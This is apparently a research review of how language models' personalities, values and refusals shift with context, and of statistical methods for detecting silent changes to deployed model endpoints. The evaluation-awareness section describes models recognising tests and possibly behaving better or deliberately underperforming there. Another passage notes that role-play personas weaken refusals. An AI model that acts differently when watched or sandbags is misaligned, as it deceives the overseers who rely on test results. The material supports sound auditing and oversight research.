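The bias was stable within each model, especially within one type of questionnaire. This could explain why the studies conflict. A model that usually agrees will get the same score whenever it repeats a questionnaire, but a different score on a reworded version where agreeing means the opposite. Yu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which controls for a preference for the first or last option but not for a tendency to agree.

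### What models report and what they do

A model's description of itself in a questionnaire may not match its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' answers to statements about themselves with their choices in scenarios based on the same statements. The models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones that showed it most in the scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also found that stable self-reports did not consistently predict behaviour.

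In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) then examined when models' self-reports do match their behaviour. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task, then had the models do it, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The four tasks were a card game with risky choices, a sycophancy test of going along with other people's answers, an honesty test of how models state their confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias (stereotypes). For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt and calculated correlations across these conditions.

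| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The last column shows whether the conditions that produced more of a behaviour after the questionnaire also did so without it. For implicit bias, they almost always did. For sycophancy, there was no relationship on average, and some models showed a strongly negative one. A model's earlier answers about going along with others apparently influenced what it did next, so removing them changed its behaviour. The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers.

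Observers' ratings can also differ from other measures. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models rated themselves on a 36-point scale, and three of them (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) also rated all the models' writing without seeing the instructions. These three agreed closely with five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts.

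Between turns 6 and 18 of an 18-turn conversation, the models' self-ratings for the strong persona rose by 0.2 points, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. The observers' ratings fell most for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). The observers rated everything written up to that point, so the drop in the last turns alone may have been larger. In a separate test with no persona, the models gave themselves 14.7 points on average and the observers gave them 2.2. A researcher who used only self-ratings would conclude that the persona was stable and that the ordinary assistant had moderate signs of ADHD.

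### Values on repetition and in different tasks

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from those behind REEF and Stemma) first compared subjective and objective tasks. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. The answers disagreed for more than half of the tweets, whereas answers to mathematical problems were highly consistent.

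The difference could arise even if the model's values are stable. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the ratio between two options' probabilities to the fifth power. If one emoji is 1.2 times as likely as the only other plausible one at temperature 1, it is about 2.5 times as likely at 0.2, and five attempts will include both emojis 81% of the time. If it starts out twice as likely, five attempts will include both only 14% of the time. A mathematical problem usually has one answer that is far more likely than the rest. The emoji answers may therefore vary mainly because several emojis suit the same tweet.

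The larger experiment is more directly about values. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and placed the answers on the same ten dimensions as a survey of about 95,000 people. They represented each model by the spread of its answers instead of a single point. Each model's answers were close together, and most models were further from even the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers conclude that each model's answers vary around a stable core.

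An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence that models' values are stable. Models' preferences between pairs of outcomes fitted a coherent ranking, which held up when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into seven languages. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that such checks change only the form of a question. They varied the task instead, asking five models to choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task.

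In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For 77% of the combinations of country and quality, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two tasks. This share was higher for subjective qualities (89%) than for objective ones (51%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

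In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including saving lives in different regions. The rough ranking of outcome categories stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model values one life in region A as much as two in region B when it has no task, a change of that size could make the rate nearly five to one in a news article.

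All five models ranked Global North countries higher when given no task than they did on average across the tasks, and they ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script. An examiner who tests a model only without a task would therefore get a biased picture of the choices it makes during tasks.

### A stable core or many personas?

These results support two views of what a model is. The first is that training gives a model a core of dispositions, and context only moves its answers some way from that core. Yu and colleagues' steady baselines, Zhang and colleagues' compact clouds and the broad order of Trhlik and colleagues' outcomes all fit this view. The second is that a model has learned from text by many kinds of people and can write like any of them, so the context selects a persona, and the ordinary assistant is just the persona that appears when nothing else is specified.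 The close adherence to assigned personalities and the large changes in trading rates fit this view.

Both views allow scores to change, so a change alone cannot decide between them. A better test would measure many models in many contexts and divide each score into parts:

$$y_{mc} = \mu + a_m + b_c + g_{mc} + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_m$ is the part that stays the same for model $m$ in every context, $b_c$ is the effect that context $c$ has on all models, and $g_{mc}$ is the effect specific to that model in that context. Suppose models A and B score 50 and 40 on caution with no task. If they score 40 and 30 when writing a Reddit post, the task has lowered both scores by 10, and A still scores 10 points higher than B. If they score 35 and 45, the order has reversed, and the scores with no task did not predict which model would be more cautious when writing the post.

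If models have a stable core, $a_m$ should be large compared with $g_{mc}$, and a model's scores in some contexts should predict its rank in held-out contexts. If context selects the persona, this prediction should fail in unfamiliar contexts. The scores should come from choices or observed behaviour, or at least from questionnaires with equal numbers of oppositely worded items, because otherwise a stable habit of agreeing could be mistaken for a stable core.

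The existing evidence suggests that context has both shared and model-specific effects. The shift towards the Global South in video scripts affected all five models, so part of it belongs to $b_c$, but the models differed in how strongly they reacted to the tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect of context depends on the trait, since the preceding conversation hardly affected implicit bias but strongly affected sycophancy.

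### Refusals and harmful answers

Safety behaviour also varies with the deployment. A model might refuse 98% of harmful requests in short conversations but 58% in long ones. If one conversation in five is long, the company could report an overall refusal rate of 90%. In a deployment where half the conversations are long, the same model would refuse only 78%.

System prompts can have effects of this size. GLM 5.2 gave far more uncensored answers about China when Berczi and Kim told it that it was Claude. A system prompt can also weaken refusals that the developer wants to keep. Lu and colleagues' work on persona directions suggests that it can do this by moving the model away from its usual assistant persona, since role-playing attacks succeeded less often when the researchers kept models close to that persona.

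Lu and colleagues found that the drift they observed depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the content of a conversation may matter more than its length. A test that only adds harmless turns before a harmful request could therefore underestimate the risk.

The effects of language and quantization on refusals need to be tested directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences between outcomes were stable under translation, but refusals may not be, because a model may have learned to refuse mainly from examples in one language. Richardeau and colleagues cite evidence on how quantization affects biases, not refusals. To measure either effect, an examiner would send the same harmful requests in each language, or to the original and the quantized copy, with everything else unchanged.

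Further training can change how a model responds to context. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure and on secure code. (Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in other areas.) Training on insecure code made the model's personality ratings depend 88% more on which persona the researchers had assigned, compared with 1% more after training on secure code. It also raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 30% to 60%.

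### Evaluation awareness

A safety test is itself a context, and a model may recognise it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better when tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it classifies the conversation as a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, it will refuse 97.2% of harmful requests in testing and 91.8% in use. Its failure rate would then be almost three times as high in use (8.2%) as in testing (2.8%), even with the same weights, system prompt and settings.

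To measure the ability, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each one to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The score is the share of questions on which the model answered "test":

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions, and $v_k$ is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". Four "test" answers out of five give a score of 0.8. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be almost useless for another.

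The 12 models distinguished tests from real use with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest score. Part of their accuracy may come from the format of the transcripts, because ordinary chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real use. However, a program that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real use would have an AUC of only 0.60, clearly lower than any of the models.

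In a separate experiment, six models each judged transcripts written by all six, and which model had written a transcript also explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues found that these differences came mainly from how the models wrote rather than from what users had asked them to do, and they adjust their scores for this.

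A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during one. Developers and outside testers therefore also count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) records a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% during training, and Apollo Research found them in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some tests for scheming. These figures are minimum estimates of how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

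Awareness of being evaluated also appears to affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed how models behaved in safety tests by strengthening or suppressing activation directions linked to this awareness. An examiner who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should therefore compare test results with records of real use, even after confirming the model's identity.

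### Can any of these traits identify a model?

A personality score mostly describes a model in the context where it was measured. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' single-turn experiment, the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variation in self-ratings. The choice of model explained only 0.3% of that variation, and 2.6% of the variation in observers' ratings. The personas were deliberately extreme, which increased their share, but a company can also write an extreme system prompt.

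Even a stable score may not distinguish one model from another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores remained stable for about four months, even though the model version changed during that time. A customer relying on those scores would have missed the change. The value core that Zhang and colleagues describe has the same weakness, because the models cluster closely together.

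Finer differences in judgement are more promising for identifying a model. Kriegmair and Wulff, in *Machine individuality* (2026), analysed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or moral each word is. They separated what all the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and its distinctive reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34% of the variation, depending on the scale, and formed consistent patterns across scales.

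Like Stemma's unusual errors, these patterns are made up of many small differences from other models' behaviour, so they could distinguish models that have the same overall personality score. An examiner would first have to show that the patterns persist when the system prompt changes before using them on Milo, and that they persist after fine-tuning before using them on Clause.

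## Can a small change to a deployed model be detected?

A customer who tested Tern-9B's endpoint in spring and still relies on it in autumn needs a test that can detect small changes, such as rounded weights or a new system prompt. But an endpoint's output also varies when the provider has changed nothing, so the test has to distinguish the effects of a change from this ordinary variation.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this ordinary variation, but what remains limits how small a change anyone can detect from outside.

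### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers round numbers after every step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also leaves 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.

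Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor (GPU) returns exactly the same bits each time it repeats a multiplication on the same data, so rounding alone doesn't make its results unpredictable. On a live server, however, the number of requests in each batch varies with demand, which can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities on several kinds of processor, also treats batch size as the source of variation on a single GPU. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab made Qwen3-8B deterministic with routines whose results don't depend on the batch, but a customer can't make a provider use them.

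Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero on the contest and 0.1 points on the larger set.

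Tiny rounding differences can change a whole answer because each token affects all later ones. In one case, two set-ups produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". The first set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The difference between the two tokens' scores had changed by about 0.125, which is one rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32.

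The number format has a similar effect. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 rounds more finely, and a provider may run the same checkpoint in either. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on the same hardware at temperature zero. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

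Rounding changed the text only where the model was almost undecided between tokens. With TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 mathematics problems, 59 pairs of answers differed. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly equal in BF16. Where the answers agreed, the median gap was 5.9, which makes the top token about 365 times as likely as the next.

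### Model Equality Testing

Since single answers vary, a customer has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The customer collects one sample of responses from a trusted reference and another from the endpoint, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the weights, or the endpoint itself at an earlier date. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probability distributions of the reference's and the endpoint's responses, the hypotheses are:

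$$H_0: P = Q, \qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

Long responses hardly ever repeat word for word, so counting exact matches would reveal little. Model Equality Testing (MET) instead uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two responses are, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

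The first two terms are the average similarity between two reference responses and between two endpoint responses. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference response and an endpoint response. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which the strings agree:

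$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Take three four-word responses: "a red fox ran", "a red dog ran" and "one old dog sat". The first and second have the same word at three positions, the second and third at one, and the first and third at none. Each response matches itself at all four.

Suppose the reference produces the first or second response with equal probability, and the endpoint produces the second or third with equal probability. Two responses from the reference agree at (4 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.5 positions on average. Two from the endpoint agree at (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and one from each agree at (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2. The MMD is 3.5 + 2.5 − 2×2 = 2.

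With real samples, the MMD is seldom exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. To find out how large it can get by chance, the customer can pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat the random split many times. If 1% of the splits give an MMD at least as high as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so the MMD misses differences that lie only in how words are combined across positions. If the reference answers "heads heads" or "tails tails" equally often, and the endpoint answers "heads tails" or "tails heads" equally often, the two have no answer in common. The MMD is still zero, because each word is equally frequent at each position. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that common changes, such as quantization, do alter the frequencies at individual positions.

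### What MET can detect

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia at temperature 1. They compared the original 32-bit models with altered versions, using an average of ten responses per prompt from each. The test allowed a false positive rate of 5% and had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration in about three quarters of trials.

Power varied greatly between models and alterations. The table shows the share of trials in which MET reported a difference. A watermark here is a statistical pattern in word choice that a provider adds so that it can later recognise the text.

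| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged Gemma 2 9B with 8-bit weights no more often than it flagged the unchanged model. A customer should therefore measure the test's power on the model they use before treating a pass as evidence that the model hasn't changed.

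MET was also weak at distinguishing a model's FP16 version from the 32-bit original. This hardly matters for most customers, because providers commonly serve models at 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a very low learning rate. After one pass through the training examples (42 steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. The test prompts came from Wikipedia, but this was true even when the training examples were code. Fine-tuning on one subject had slightly changed the model's writing on others, so a customer can run the test without guessing what the provider trained the model to do.

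In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at 31 endpoints run by nine companies. They counted an endpoint as different only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven did, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and its text was less varied. In the published examples, a prompt ended partway through a book title. All three of Perplexity's continuations gave the same publisher and year, while the original's varied.

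Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had said that it used quantization. If it quantized the models behind these endpoints, passing is weak evidence that a model's weights are unrounded. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

### Tracking the scores of a single token

MET needs hundreds of responses per test, which is expensive for a customer who wants to check every hour. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) needs only one token per response. It uses the log probabilities that some endpoints return for the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. These show how likely each token was, which can't be seen from a single sampled token.

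The probabilities also vary without any change of model. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. Their method therefore compares averages:

1. Send "x" to the endpoint ten times and record the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each token $i$ that appears in the lists, calculate its average log-probability on the first date, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and on the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
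4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose two tokens average −0.50 and −1.00 on the first date, and −0.53 and −0.95 on the second. Then $S$ is (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04. As with MET, the customer shuffles the 20 responses between the dates to see how often chance alone gives a value this high.

A prompt of one arbitrary letter is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the scores for almost any input. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

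Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. They made 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They then compared their method with MET and with a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

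| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking reliably detected a single step of fine-tuning. It also detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas MET became reliable only when half the weights were deleted. All three methods did worse on fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. In one small model, a single step of this kind of fine-tuning changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

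However, the laboratory setup had less random variation than a real service. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their requests with random traffic to make the batches realistic, but a commercial provider may also send successive requests to different types of GPU.

### Log-probability tracking on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At that frequency, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they set a much stricter rule. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the next and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would almost certainly miss a single step of fine-tuning.

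Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all of them serving models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to check the suspected changes against. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details when asked about earlier suspected changes, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

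The method works only where providers return log-probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so the cheapest form of the test no longer worked there. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the letter "x" as a probe and continuing to answer it with the old model.

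### B3IT: watching inputs that are nearly tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieve similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses "border inputs", for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same score.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first one's score is higher by $g$. At temperature $T$, the first token has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. The next table shows how $p$ changes if a small alteration to the weights raises $g$ by 0.02.

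| Gap before and after | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.02 | 50.0% → 50.5% | 50.0% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 88.1% |
| 3 → 3.02 | 95.26% → 95.35% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, a customer would need about 100,000 responses to notice the shift from 50.0% to 50.5%, but a few dozen would be enough to detect the same change to the model at temperature 0.01. Lowering the temperature helps only when the tokens are nearly tied. With a gap of 3, the model picks the first token almost every time both before and after the change, so the customer can't detect the change from the responses.

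In this two-token case, the amount of information that one response gives about a small change in $g$ is:

$$I = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is 0.5, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises $I$ from 0.25 to 25. With a gap of 3, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and $I$ falls from 0.045 to practically zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and disappears if they are not.

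Exact ties between scores occur almost entirely because computers round the scores. Small differences between batches can then change the result. This variation makes other tests harder, but it helps a customer find border inputs, because their answers vary at temperature zero.

B3IT first sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero. It keeps five that produced more than one answer and samples each 50 times as a reference. For each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and measures the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the answers' frequencies. If the reference answers were half "yes" and half "no" and the three new answers are all "yes", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

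If a prompt is evenly tied between two answers, three responses from an unchanged model will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt is not enough. With five such prompts, if they are independent, the three responses will agree on every prompt in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. MET reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

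Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. If an input was a border input at one provider, it was more likely to be one at another provider of the same model, but this barely changed its chance of being one for a different model. Border inputs are therefore useful for detecting changes, but no one has tested whether they could identify an unknown model.

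In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To rule out brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one case, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model twice the size. Two other cases involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version in the same month, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same.

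### FLIPS: recognising a configuration

MET, log-probability tracking and B3IT each compare an endpoint with one reference. A regulator who has examined many instances may also want to know which one an endpoint is serving, so they can reuse the results for that instance. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to identify it.

FLIPS prompts a model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones. Models are bad at this task because at most steps they give one word a much higher probability than the other. The sequence therefore follows a hidden pattern that depends on the weights, the system prompt and the temperature.

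Suppose a model switches to the other word 80% of the time at temperature 1, whatever came before. Switching is four times as likely as repeating. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises this ratio to the power 2.5, which makes it 32 to 1, so the model switches about 97% of the time. In 100 steps, it would switch about 80 times at temperature 1, with a standard deviation of 4, and about 97 times at 0.4. A single sequence would usually be enough to tell which temperature the provider had set.

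FLIPS calculates 57 statistics for each sequence. They include 31 from a suite designed by the US standards institute NIST to test random number generators, and others that measure how each bit depends on earlier ones. XGBoost, the decision-tree classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues used on web agents, first identifies the model, then identifies which of that model's known configurations is in use.

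Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 instances of 25 models with public weights. They ran each model at four temperatures and with four system prompts, and added quantized versions of four models and abliterated versions of five. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the correct instance 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. LLMmap, which they retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33%.

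Some settings were much easier to recognise than others. Without a system prompt, FLIPS recognised an average of 98% of samples across models at temperature 0.4, but 72% at temperature 1. It recognised 86% of samples with a system prompt known to make models more harmful, but only 57% with a prompt that assigned a conservative persona and 55% with one that assigned a liberal persona. It rarely confused two different models, so most errors were between configurations of the same model.

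### Configurations that FLIPS has not seen

A provider can write a system prompt that no regulator has examined, and FLIPS should then return "unseen". To test this, Richardeau and colleagues held out 10% of the instances. FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from these instances, but only 23% of the samples it flagged came from them. In 1,000 tests, about 96 of them on unseen instances, it would flag about 170, roughly 40 of them correctly, and miss the other 56 or so unseen cases.

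FLIPS has trouble recognizing an instance as new when it differs only slightly from a known one. For 91% of the unseen samples, the known instance that FLIPS chose differed from the true one in a single setting, such as the system prompt. When every unseen instance differed from all known ones in at least two settings, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. So if the rail company made a small change to Milo's system prompt after an examination, FLIPS would probably match Milo to the version already examined.

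A regulator often has an easier task, because the provider has declared which instance it serves. The regulator then only needs to compare the endpoint with that instance, as in MET, instead of with every instance on file. Richardeau and colleagues did not test binary sequences for this kind of comparison, and the poor results on unseen instances don't show how well they would work.

### Finding the cause

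An alarm shows that the distribution of responses has changed, but the causes can be very different. In one of the 37 cases that log-probability tracking detected, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider had superficially changed the tokenizer. In the Together AI case that B3IT detected, the provider had replaced the whole model. Perplexity's less varied text in 2024 could have come from altered weights or from different sampling settings.

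B3IT would probably report a change if a provider switched the number format from BF16 to FP16 but kept the same checkpoint. Du and colleagues found many exact ties in BF16, and FP16's finer rounding would break some of them.

If the weights are public, the customer can look for the cause of a change by running them in several configurations and testing which one matches the endpoint's new behaviour. If 4-bit weights match and 16-bit weights do not, quantization is a plausible explanation, though an untried configuration might match equally well. If the model is closed, the customer can compare the endpoint only with its own earlier behaviour, and needs the provider to explain the difference.

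### Deciding whether the change matters

A detectable change may make no practical difference. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16, 26% of its answers to a set of programming tasks stayed identical, but 98% had the same outcome when the researchers ran the code. The switch mattered more in mathematics, where 19% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Such reversals can cancel out in the overall score, but a user could still get a different result on a particular problem.

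The size of a statistical difference between two systems is also only a rough guide to how differently they perform. Gao and colleagues found that, across endpoints and altered models, the MMD between two systems explained 39% of the variation in the gap between their programming scores. Some pairs had a high MMD and similar scores because both systems failed most of the tasks, but in different ways.

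A sensitive monitor can also miss changes that matter. A provider could make answers shorter at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends a response. This might not change the first token, which is all that log-probability tracking and B3IT examine. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that worsened Claude's responses for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault in 16% of requests would shift the average frequencies by at most 16 percentage points, which would probably not have met the rule that B3IT used on live endpoints.

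To learn whether a change affects their own work, customers have to test the model on that work. They can still use a two-sample test, but compare how often the answers are correct instead of how they are worded. This takes many more questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, at a 5% false positive rate, they need about 1,100 questions before the change and 1,100 after. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running a cheap monitor all the time and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. Customers who rely on long answers would also need to run the fuller test periodically, even without an alarm, because the monitor checks only the first token.

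## What can tie a served model to its name more firmly than a statistical test?

A customer whose monitor raises an alarm knows that the endpoint has changed, but not whether the provider has broken a promise. Statistical tests also become much weaker when only some requests go to a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with responses from their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the responses, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an unchanged model. A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), allows for the many configurations in which honest providers serve a model. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The customer needs help from the developer or the provider to get firmer evidence.

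### What a model name promises

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and providers often put its date in the name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page from 2025, recommends dated names for production because aliases are redirected, typically within a week of a new release. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, snapshots with the same date are identical across all platforms.

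A customer can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by the form of the name. Neither claude-sonnet-4-5 nor claude-sonnet-4-6 includes a date, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind undated names of the newer kind, and calls it a common misconception that such names can switch to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only name it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra.

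Providers intend some names to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models under the name chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The name's definition also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to paying subscribers from August. Requests for gpt-5.6 go to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family.

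A system can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, three days after releasing them. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a change were unannounced, customers would have to find it themselves. This is harder with GPT-6 Astra, which offers neither log-probabilities nor a choice of temperature, so customers can't use log-probability tracking or the temperature-zero sampling that B3IT uses.

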